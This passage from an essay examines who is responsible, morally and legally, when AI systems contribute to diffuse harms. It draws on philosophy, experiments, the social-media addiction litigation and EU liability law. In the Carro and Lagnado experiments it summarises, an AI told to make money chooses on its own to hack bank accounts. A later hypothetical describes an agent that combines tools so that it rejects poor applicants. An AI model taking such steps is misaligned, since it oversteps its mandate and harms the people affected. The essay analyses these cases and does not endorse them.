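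On the high street, the bank, the company that sold it the model, the landlords, and the customers who shopped elsewhere would all start out responsible, and nobody would have to prove what went on in the bank's meetings. But few people would accept that a customer who drove to a cheaper supermarket starts out as responsible as the bank. Floridi can reply that the customer would soon be excused, presumably because they could not have known or changed much. This brings back the conditions of knowledge and control, but as a defence, which puts the burden of proof on the people who are more likely to have the records.

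In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should themselves take responsibility for unintended harm from their systems, even if they don't deserve blame. The argument draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by did. Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled in a similar way with what their systems do, because the systems come from their work. They could take responsibility, for instance, by explaining what happened and helping to put it right.

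The people who built the lending model could do a lot of good in this way by publishing how it scored the shops, helping the bank change it, and pressing the bank to offer new loans. But they might be apologising for a cut-off score that directors chose, and engineers cannot pay to reopen a street of shops. The approach works best if the organisation that profited from the system also takes responsibility, and it offers the shopkeepers nothing if the bank declines.

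### A shared duty to change the structure

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) begins with Sandy, a single mother whose building is due for redevelopment. She finally finds another apartment she can afford within reach of her job, but the landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent. She doesn't have the money and faces homelessness. The people she deals with follow the normal rules, and some are kind to her. Young calls such cases structural injustice because the harm comes from the combined effect of many people's ordinary, accepted actions.

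Young thought that blame works when investigators can identify a wrongdoer whose conduct departed from an acceptable background, but in Sandy's case the background itself is unacceptable. Young therefore proposed a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a duty to work with others to change it. The duty concerns the future and does not imply guilt. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and their ability to act with others. The model still allows people to blame deliberate wrongdoers.

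For the high street, this duty would fall on lenders, landlords, the council, customers and the shopkeepers themselves. The bank would have to do more than a customer because it can change its lending rule. Assigning the duty would only require showing that lending rules of this kind contribute to the decline of shopping streets. That is still a causal claim, but researchers could establish it by comparing many towns. Nobody would need to work out which of the ten refusals were decisive in this town, or whether the bank's officers would have refused the same shops without the model.

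In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that a duty without blame lets people off too easily. If the bank had a duty last year to help change things and did nothing, it is now guilty of failing in that duty. If it can never become guilty, it can ignore the duty every year. This objection seems right, but it improves Young's account more than it damages it. A bank that did not know its rule was harming streets may deserve no blame for the first street harmed, but it does deserve blame for the next if it has seen the evidence and kept the rule.

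### When everyone shares responsibility

Floridi and Young both face the objection that nobody takes responsibility when everybody shares it. The bank waits for the council to act, the council waits for the landlords, and nobody acts before the last shop closes.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe two ways accountability for harm involving AI can fail. It can be spread so widely that no one has to answer, or it can fall on an AI system, which cannot be punished or feel remorse. From 15 earlier papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they identified 20 conditions under which they think accountability is impossible however hard people try. They also point to research suggesting that some organisations benefit from these conditions and maintain them.

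The claim applies only while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. The bank's board could change that arrangement by appointing one executive who must explain the lending model's effects and has the power to withdraw it. The interviews are evidence of how professionals see the problem, not of how often accountability fails in practice.

Shared responsibility can be unequal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For each risk within their expertise, they rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily").

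Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the groups most vulnerable to harm. One expert argued that giving responsibility to people with so little influence would add to the harm. Young would have agreed that these people have less power, but she thought victims share responsibility because they have the strongest interest in change and often understand the problem best.

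The study shows that experts can agree on who should do most. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the two groups rated highest could each still wait for the other to act. The ratings also combine three questions: who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. An expert might give developers a 5 because they can fix a problem, even if the expert doesn't think they caused it. The ratings concern future risks, so they don't show whom the experts would blame for a street that has already failed.

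### Consequences that nobody could foresee

The effects of an action continue indefinitely, so any account that makes people responsible for distant effects has to set a limit. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman used the example to criticize consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its consequences. He argued that if we cannot know most of those consequences, consequentialists have almost no idea which actions are right.

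The bank's refusal of one loan changes when the baker locks up and which bus she catches. This slightly delays other people, and over the years these delays affect who meets whom and which children are born. Hilary Greaves replied to Lenman in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such effects usually don't matter to the decision. The refusal might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might approval, and nobody has any reason to think either is more likely to. Greaves called this situation simple cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, so only the foreseeable ones need to be considered.

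She was more worried about complex cluelessness, in which people have some reasons to expect one action's unforeseeable effects to be better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a donation that saves a child from malaria. The child's survival may affect population size, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that would be good. A bank deciding whether to support every struggling high street might face the same difficulty. Without its support, shop closures could send a town into decline, or they could make room for housing and new kinds of business.

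Friederich thinks the difference between these two kinds of cluelessness often depends on whether an action causes its effects sensitively or insensitively. Causation is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break the link. Flipping a switch turns on a lamp in all sorts of weather, whoever is in the room, so that link is fairly insensitive. But if two people meet because a pedestrian held up the traffic, and they later have a son, the son's existence also depends on countless other details, so it is arbitrary to pick out the pedestrian as the cause.

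This distinction suggests limiting responsibility by how sensitive the causal link is, rather than by how distant the harm is. A rule that refuses credit to nearly every small shop would close shops in many towns, in good years and bad, whoever the shopkeepers were. That link is insensitive, even though it takes four years and involves other people's choices. The refusals also happened to affect marriages and births, but through sensitive links, so nobody should be held responsible for those effects.

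However, insensitive effects are not always foreseeable. Friederich describes a traveller who comes to a fork in the road on her way to the harbour. Whether she catches her boat depends reliably on which road she takes, but she cannot know which one is right. A developer choosing between two untested settings may be in the same position, although the developer can often run a test first.

### Why the unforeseeable should not paralyse anyone

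In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the unforeseeable future is an even bigger problem for people who reject consequentialism, many of whom believe that doing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. Suppose a drive to the shops changes the identities of so many future people that it causes 1,000 early deaths and prevents 1,000 others. For a consequentialist, these cancel out. But if causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the drive has the moral weight of 1,000 deaths against it. Nearly every other action has similar effects, so on this reasoning people should do as little as possible. A bank, for example, would have a powerful reason not to grant even harmless loans.

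Almost everyone agrees that this conclusion is absurd, but they dispute which premise to give up. One reply is that before the drive, each person is as likely to gain from it as to lose, so it worsens nobody's prospects, and everyone could reasonably accept a rule that lets people drive to the shops. Another is that most of the later deaths result from other people's free choices, which weakens the driver's connection to those deaths. The second reply is risky for anyone concerned with distant harm, because it would also excuse a platform whose ranking leads readers to attack strangers.

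Mogensen and MacAskill prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future, so that the expected good is large enough to outweigh the harm. But Friederich argues that attempts to improve it are prone to backfire, and that focusing on the long term can make complex cluelessness worse.

The reply about prospects fits the lending case better. Under it, the bank has an excuse for the births and marriages it affected at random, because nobody could expect to be worse off because of them. The bank has no such excuse for harming the street's shopkeepers, since anyone who knew about the rule could have predicted that they were more likely to lose than to gain.

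### How people assign responsibility in experiments

Philosophers' accounts of responsibility may not match how juries, voters or customers judge it. In the five experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado gave British and American participants a short story about a user and an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. They also rated how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

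In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Henry asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Henry 42.2. They also blamed the AI more, by 78.4 to 45.0. Later experiments, with about 160 participants each, changed who chose what and added the system's developer. They produced these causal ratings:

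| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| AI chooses the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| AI chooses the goal as well | 48.1 | 78.2 | – |
| User orders the hacking; developer knew of the danger | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| AI chooses the hacking; developer skipped safety tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

Participants mostly picked whoever had chosen the crime, even if the AI did the hacking. They also judged people more harshly than machines. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the AI told Henry to make money quickly and he chose to hack the bank, Henry's rating was 92.7 and the AI's was 27.4.

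When the AI chose to hack, adding a careless developer reduced the user's causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1 and did not significantly change the AI's. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human in the chain reduces the responsibility of other humans but not of the AI. The evidence does not establish this, because the comparison is between two experiments whose stories differed in other ways, and the developer's effect on the user was not significantly different from its effect on the AI. One of those differences does favour their reading. In the version with the developer, the user went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse.

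The ratings suggest that responsibility does not disappear when it is shared. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount, and adding the developer lowered the user's rating but raised the total from about 130 to about 193. When the story described the AI as a language model plus a separate tool that carried out its plans, the user's causal rating fell to 25.0, about half what it had been, although the user had done nothing different. A company might make the people around its system look less responsible in the same way by describing the system as a long list of components.

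Participants blamed a developer who had skipped the safety tests about as much as one who had found the danger and released the system anyway (average ratings of 82.2 and 77.8), even though they thought the first was less able to foresee the harm (61.7 against 80.8). Ordinary people don't seem to accept ignorance as an excuse from someone who should have checked, which counts against judging responsibility only by the agent's own beliefs, as Beckers does. But the user's behaviour also differed between the two stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the developer knew.

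All the stories describe a short chain in which one request leads to one break-in and the money disappears. Each involves a crime and explains who did what. In the first experiment, 18% of participants' written explanations referred to somebody breaking a moral, social or legal rule. In the lending case, nobody breaks the law, the harm takes years, and no investigator can confidently describe the whole chain. People might rate the bank's developers much lower than the developer in these stories, even if the bank's model did more damage.

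## What courts and regulators require as proof

Jurors may judge a careless developer as harshly as the participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments did, but the claimant must still prove what the law requires. In a negligence claim, the usual route for unintended harm, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was both a factual and a legal cause of an injury. The but-for and NESS tests are meant to establish factual cause. Legal cause, which American lawyers often call proximate cause, concerns whether the connection between the failure and the injury is close enough to make the defendant liable.

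The 1961 case *The Wagon Mound* shows the difference between causing harm and being legally liable for it. A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The leak was a factual cause of the fire, but the ship's operator did not have to pay for the damage because nobody on the ship could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

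Although the bank could probably have foreseen the high street's decline, most claims against it would fail because courts in the US and England rarely award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The café owner whose trade fell after the bakery closed would probably have no claim, even with perfect proof of cause.

### Doubling the risk

In American and English civil cases, the claimant has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true. In German courts, the judge normally has to be convinced, which is a higher standard. Either standard can be difficult to meet with statistical evidence, because a study of thousands of people rarely shows which of them an exposure injured.

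Some courts therefore ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people would develop an illness anyway, and 25 in 1,000 develop it after an exposure. Of every 25 exposed patients, 15 would have stayed well without the exposure, so a patient we know nothing else about has a 60% chance of being one of them. This percentage is the attributable fraction applied to one person, and it exceeds 50% when the exposure more than doubles the risk.

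A federal appeals court in California used this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995. Two children had been born with deformed limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Such defects also occur without the drug, so the court required evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. The families' experts had no such evidence, and the families lost.

The threshold can miss a lot of harm. In Felton's invented school, the app raised its users' risk of depression from 8% to 14%. It was responsible for 43% of the cases among users, but on these figures alone every depressed user would lose in court. If their lawyers relied on a trial in which users quit the app, which put the risk without it at 13%, the app would seem responsible for only 7% of the cases.

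Evidence about an individual can change the probability that an app caused their illness. Suppose 16 users are ill, 10 of whom would have been ill anyway. Six of those 10 fell ill just after a bereavement, and no other patient had been bereaved. The probability that the app caused the illness is then 60% for a patient who had not been bereaved, compared with 37.5% across all 16.

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the more basic objection that an exposure can harm people by making them ill sooner. An exposure that brought every patient's illness forward by five years would injure all of them, but a study that counted cases over whole lifetimes might find almost no increase. The lack of a doubled risk is therefore much weaker evidence for a defendant than a doubled risk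 is for a claimant.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

K.G.M. v. Meta, in Los Angeles, was the first personal injury case over social media addiction to go to trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom her lawyers called Kaley, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. According to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026), she said her non-stop use had caused anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

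Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Kaley's lawyers therefore blamed the design of the apps, especially endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. Hilbert also lists beauty filters and poor age checks among the design choices that the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, treated as outside Section 230.

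Design and content are hard to separate because they work together. Nobody would keep scrolling through an endless feed of blank pages, and the same posts might have done little damage in an app that stopped after twenty. When the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused to end the case before trial, it confirmed that Meta could tell the jury that content had caused the injuries. But the court would not grant immunity merely because the harm also depended on content. Nearly everything people do on social media involves somebody's content, so a platform could almost never be liable for its design if that were enough for immunity.

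The expert evidence had to support both general causation, meaning that the apps can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that they caused Kaley's. In September 2025 the companies tried to exclude eleven experts on general causation. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) explains that California judges have to check whether such testimony has enough scientific backing. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) reports that Kuhl found the experts' methods reliable and admitted ten of the eleven. She left the jury to decide whether their conclusions were right.

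Kuhl barred the experts from discussing what the companies had intended, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). At a hearing that October, a defence lawyer argued that only an expert could identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Kuhl asked how the law should then treat someone who was distressed but had never seen a doctor.

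Meta's main defence was that Kaley's problems came from her family. Its lawyers quoted teenage messages and private writings in which she complained about her mother, and examined her therapists' notes in detail, according to Ta Nea's *Ηττα* (2026). They also argued that Instagram had given her a helpful escape. Meta stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for an average of one minute a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*.

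Meta's account of Kaley's home life could be entirely true and her claim could still succeed, because her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. Judges can add the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. YouTube's figure of one minute a day was a more direct defense, because it suggested that YouTube's contribution was trivial.

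The judge also told jurors they could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or recommending that content to Kaley, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*. They could consider only harm from the platforms' design or operation.

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and found for Kaley by ten votes to two on 25 March 2026. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and that Meta knew or should have known of the danger to minors. They reached the same findings about YouTube, and found that both companies had failed to warn users adequately. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

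The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, according to Pearl Cohen's *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (2026). These shares divide the damages between the two companies, but they do not measure how much of Kaley's illness she would have avoided if she had never used the apps.

The verdict is also limited evidence about AI because jurors could not blame the companies for recommending particular posts, so they did not decide whether ranking algorithms had harmed her. Another court might allow that claim. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm's selection of videos is the platform's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Hilbert notes that appeals courts disagree on this question, which the Supreme Court has not settled.

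In June 2026, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley, regardless of which posts Kaley saw there, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Google and Meta both filed notices of appeal in July. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta's position that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". On appeal, the companies will probably argue that the inference from design features to Kaley's illness was too weak, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

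A second Los Angeles trial, involving two other teenagers, ended before opening statements. Meta settled with the last plaintiff on 30 October and Snap announced its settlement on 2 November, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). By early November 2026, Kaley's was still the only personal injury claim in the Los Angeles litigation to have reached a verdict, and no appeals court had reviewed it. According to the report, settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, so researchers lose evidence they could have used.

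### One injury and a whole society

Kaley's verdict would be correct even if the same features did no harm to most people. Suppose automatic play seriously injures 1 teenager in 100 and harmlessly entertains the other 99. A jury that hears the injured teenager's case should find for her, but it will have learned nothing about the other 99. Conversely, the app in Felton's school did a great deal of damage, but no pupil could use the statistics to prove a claim.

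Adding more cases would not solve this problem. Kaley's claim was one of more than 3,000 individual claims against the four companies. Courts pick a few as test cases to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Even test cases chosen at random would represent only people who believe social media injured them, rather than users in general.

Public authorities bring claims closer to Smuha's societal harm. One is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as public health. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million a jury had already imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). US school districts have filed more than 1,300 complaints claiming that the platforms distract pupils and have caused a mental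 health crisis. The companies settled the first case due for trial, brought by a rural Kentucky district, for $27 million, so no jury has weighed the evidence in a school case.

In a federal trial that began that month, a coalition of 29 states accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use and of misleading people about their safety. To prove deception, a state has to show what a company said and what it knew, which is much easier than tracing a teenager's depression to a feature. Meta replied that the main psychiatric manuals do not recognise social media addiction as a disorder. That is a fair point about diagnosis, but a habit can lead to lost sleep or depression even if it is not a recognised disorder.

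The trial did not settle the question. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Meta reached agreements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and promised changes for teenage users. Of that, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with the other platforms. The amount shows how much Meta thought it might lose, but the settlement, like the RealPage settlements, is not a finding that the product caused harm.

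### Shifting the burden of proof

Claimants often cannot prove what caused the harm because the defendant has the records. Hilbert proposes that when an AI system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, US courts should presume that the system was defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

The European Union has adopted a narrower version. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It expressly covers software, which includes AI systems. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in two ways.

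The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The second is a set of presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence,
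- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must presume the causal link. In technically or scientifically complex cases, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

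These rules could help someone in Kaley's position, because the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers death, physical injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone. This excludes tenants who paid inflated rents, Dutch families whom the tax authority pushed into debt, and almost everyone on the high street. The easier proof rules therefore do not help with most of the distant harms that researchers have studied, because the directive gives nobody a right to claim for them.

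In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have filled part of this gap. It covered claims based on fault, for which national law often allows a wider range of losses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output, if the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.

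However, the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. If the bank had failed to test its model, a court could have presumed that this failure produced the bakery's low score. The baker would have had to prove that the low score closed the shop, and others on the street would have had to prove much more. The proposal dealt with the steps up to the model's output, but distant harm depends mostly on what happens afterwards.

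The proposal made little progress while the EU negotiated the AI Act and the product directive. In 2024 a study for the European Parliament recommended turning it into a broader law on software, while industry groups argued that the other two laws made it unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that people harmed by AI would face 27 different national systems. The Commission formally withdrew it later that year.

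### Paying without knowing who did it

Courts have occasionally made companies pay when the claimant could not show which of them had caused the injury. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women sued over DES, a drug that their mothers had taken during pregnancy and that could cause cancer in daughters decades later. About 200 companies had made it, and few families still knew which company's pills they had bought. California's Supreme Court ruled that each defendant could be liable for a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills the mother took.

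Market-share liability solves one part of the many hands problem, but AI cases rarely fit it. DES was the same drug whoever made it, and scientists already knew what harm it could cause. Chatbots and ranking algorithms differ from one company to another, and users usually know which ones they used. But they can't prove that the product made them ill, and dividing liability by market share doesn't help them do so.

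A compensation fund can pay without deciding the cause. Hilbert's main example is the US vaccine fund, which is funded by a tax on every dose. It presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries, though the government can rebut this. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The US scheme for radiation exposure pays when the exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the illness. Hilbert sees such schemes as a supplement to lawsuits.

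A fund for AI harm would have trouble deciding whom to pay. The vaccine fund presumes causation mostly for uncommon injuries that appear within a set time after the dose, whereas mania and depression are common and have many causes. If ChatGPT caused only one in seven of the mental health emergencies among its users, a fund that paid for all of them would send most of its money to people whom ChatGPT had not harmed. The fund also couldn't remedy harms such as the closure of high street shops or the loss of trust in the courts, since it pays individuals and these harms are spread across society.

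### Duties that apply before anyone proves harm

Smuha concluded from such difficulties that societal harm needs a different kind of law, and took environmental law as the model. That law requires a government to study a new motorway's effects even if nobody has shown that the road made them ill. She proposed three measures for AI: mandatory impact assessments that the public can comment on, independent public monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to obtain information, take part in decisions and go to court without showing individual harm. These rights would let a resident of the failing high street demand the bank's assessment of its lending rule even if the bank had never refused them a loan.

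The EU's Digital Services Act puts part of this into practice for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess the "systemic risks" of its design and algorithms at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include foreseeable negative effects on elections, public debate, public health, children and mental well-being. The company must then take reasonable and effective measures against them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it proves that the company neglected these duties, and it does not have to identify anyone the company injured.

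The act also addresses the problem that only companies have the records. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data, including results from the platforms' own tests of new features, to study systemic risks. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. Such data could have helped show what Facebook's algorithm promoted in Myanmar, although the right covers only risks within the EU. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under another part of the same rules. Researchers cannot make a platform run a new experiment, so they can examine only the comparisons that a company has already made or that they can construct from its data.

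The AI Act imposes its own systemic-risk duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to belong to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, secure the model, and report serious incidents. Incident reports suit sudden failures better than slow ones, such as a gradual loss of interest in other points of view, which never becomes an incident. Anyone can also complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, which is a small step towards Smuha's third proposal. But a complaint doesn't entitle the person to a court ruling on whether a system is damaging society.

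### Lawful choices that add up

These laws can fail to prevent harm even when every company obeys them. This is the main argument of *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), which describes a "regulatory blind spot" around the combined effect of many design decisions that are each lawful. An endless feed on one app, a persuasive assistant on another and personalised prices in a shop might each pass inspection, yet together they could change how a population gets information, how it judges it and how it behaves. The board calls these informational, cognitive and behavioural risks.

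Kommerskollegium finds that EU rules on political advertising and unfair commercial practices, along with the proposed Digital Fairness Act, address parts of the problem but are too narrow or mainly protect individual consumers. It wants the Commission to explain how the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties apply to designs that influence behaviour, and to give regulators better access to data. It does not ask for a new law.

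Kommerskollegium understates what the Digital Services Act already covers, since a company has to assess effects on public debate even when all its content and features are legal. The board is more convincing about effects that cross company boundaries. Each platform assesses only its own service, so ten platforms could each find a small, acceptable effect, and nobody would be responsible for adding them up. Smaller companies do not have to make these assessments. The board admits that there is little direct evidence of such cumulative effects on trade, so its analysis is stronger on where the law would miss a harm than on how large that harm is.

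### The case against weaker proof

Critics of easier proof requirements object that they make companies pay for harm they did not cause, which is unfair and can also deprive people of useful products. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits, although studies had not shown that it caused birth defects. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the regulator approved one with the same active ingredients. The vaccine fund exists because lawsuits in the 1980s drove manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply of childhood vaccines.

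The size of the error depends on the rule. Suppose an assistant raises the risk of an illness by half, so that 9,000 users become ill and 3,000 of them would otherwise have stayed well. Each illness costs $100,000, so the company has caused $300 million of harm. If everyone who is ill sues, and the only evidence is statistical, three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Company pays | Each ill user receives |
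|---|---|---|
| Claimant must show that the assistant more likely than not caused the illness | $0 | $0 |
| Court presumes cause and the company cannot rebut it | $900 million | $100,000 |
| Company pays in proportion to the chance that it caused the illness | $300 million | $33,333 |

The traditional rule gives the company no financial reason to fix the assistant, and the presumption makes the company pay for three times the harm the assistant caused. Proportional payment gets the total right, but it pays too little to every user the assistant made ill and pays something to every user whose illness it did not cause. It also requires a reliable estimate of the increase in risk, which researchers seldom have for AI. The traditional rule can also make companies pay too much. If the assistant had tripled the risk, it would have caused 6,000 of the 9,000 illnesses, but the company would pay for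 all 9,000.

The company gets no credit under any of these rules for people it helped. If the assistant also prevented 3,000 other illnesses, users would be no worse off overall, but the company would still face claims from those who became ill. The company might respond by withdrawing a product that does as much good as harm.

In response to the related worry about innovation, Kommerskollegium argues that medicines, food additives and financial products all face checks before sale and continuing safety duties, yet these industries still innovate. The comparison is a stronger argument for a duty to test than for liability without proof. A drug company can usually use a randomised trial to show that its product is safe, but no accepted test would let a platform show that its feed has not damaged public debate. A platform may therefore be unable to rebut a presumption against it, even if the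 law allows it to try.

The objection is much weaker against disclosure and risk assessment, because a mistake does less harm. A company that has to introduce a feature in some regions before others and let outsiders study the results loses a few months if the feature is harmless. If it proves harmful, courts and regulators will be able to compare regions with and without the feature, which was not possible in the high street example.

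## What changes with autonomous and highly capable AI

So far, the bank's model has only scored applicants, and people have decided what to do with the scores. Suppose the bank instead gives an AI agent the goal of cutting bad loans by a tenth. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The bank's agent might buy data on local trade, raise the cut-off score for small shops, write to branch managers, and hire another company's agent to check applicants' accounts. Nobody at the bank chose these steps, although the directors set the goal.

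A longer chain of actions leaves more room for error. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being sound, 100 steps have only a 37% chance of all being sound. Steps that are harmless separately can also do harm together. One add-on might look up an applicant's postcode, and another might estimate income from a postcode. Each could pass a safety check on its own, but an agent that used both could reject every applicant from a poor district.

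Many businesses may run copies of the same agent. Suppose 1,000 shops each use one to order stock, and each copy has a 1% chance of misreading a supplier's new contract and leaving its shop out of stock. If the copies made mistakes independently, about ten shops would run out. If they all made the same mistake together, there would be a 99% chance that no shop ran out and a 1% chance that every shop did at once. This resembles outcome homogenisation, except that the agents take actions as well as make selections.

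Agents also respond to each other, as the pricing programs did, so testing one agent alone can miss what happens when many agents share a market. They can act faster than people can review their work. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 10,080 between weekly reviews.

Suppose several hundred agents in a cybersecurity test broke into a company that hosts software for thousands of businesses. The agents' logs could show which of them took part and what they did to that company, but not how the break-in affected the businesses' customers.

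### Recording what each party contributed

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose that developers build agents to keep much fuller records. These would show what an agent did at each step, which components influenced it, which company was responsible for each component, and what each company could have foreseen. The records would serve to estimate each party's causal contribution:

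contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's relevant decisions were removed)

Suppose the lending agent's actions had a 30% chance of exposing customers' bank records. Without a carelessly made add-on, the chance would have been 10%. If the bank had not given the agent access to every account, the chance would have been 25%. The add-on's maker added 20 percentage points to the risk, and the bank added 5.

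Responsibility is then proportional to contribution, if a reasonably informed company in the same position could have foreseen the harm. If both companies could have foreseen it, the add-on's maker bears four times as much responsibility as the bank. Neither can escape responsibility by not asking whether harm could result, as a loan officer could under Beckers's definition. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

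The contribution formula is a probabilistic but-for test, so it has the same trouble with overdetermination. If ten separate lenders each refused one shop on the high street, each lender's contribution would be zero, and all the responsibility would pass to institutions.

Hu and colleagues also report early experiments with monitors that read the first part of an agent's record and predict whether the agent will fail its task. The trained monitors did better than chance on four sets of test tasks. In the web-browsing tasks, one warning sign was a search that missed the point of the task, which typically appeared a quarter of the way through and carried a failure risk of 51%. A company could use such a warning to stop an agent early. But a pattern that predicts failure may not have caused it, and failing a task is different from harming somebody.

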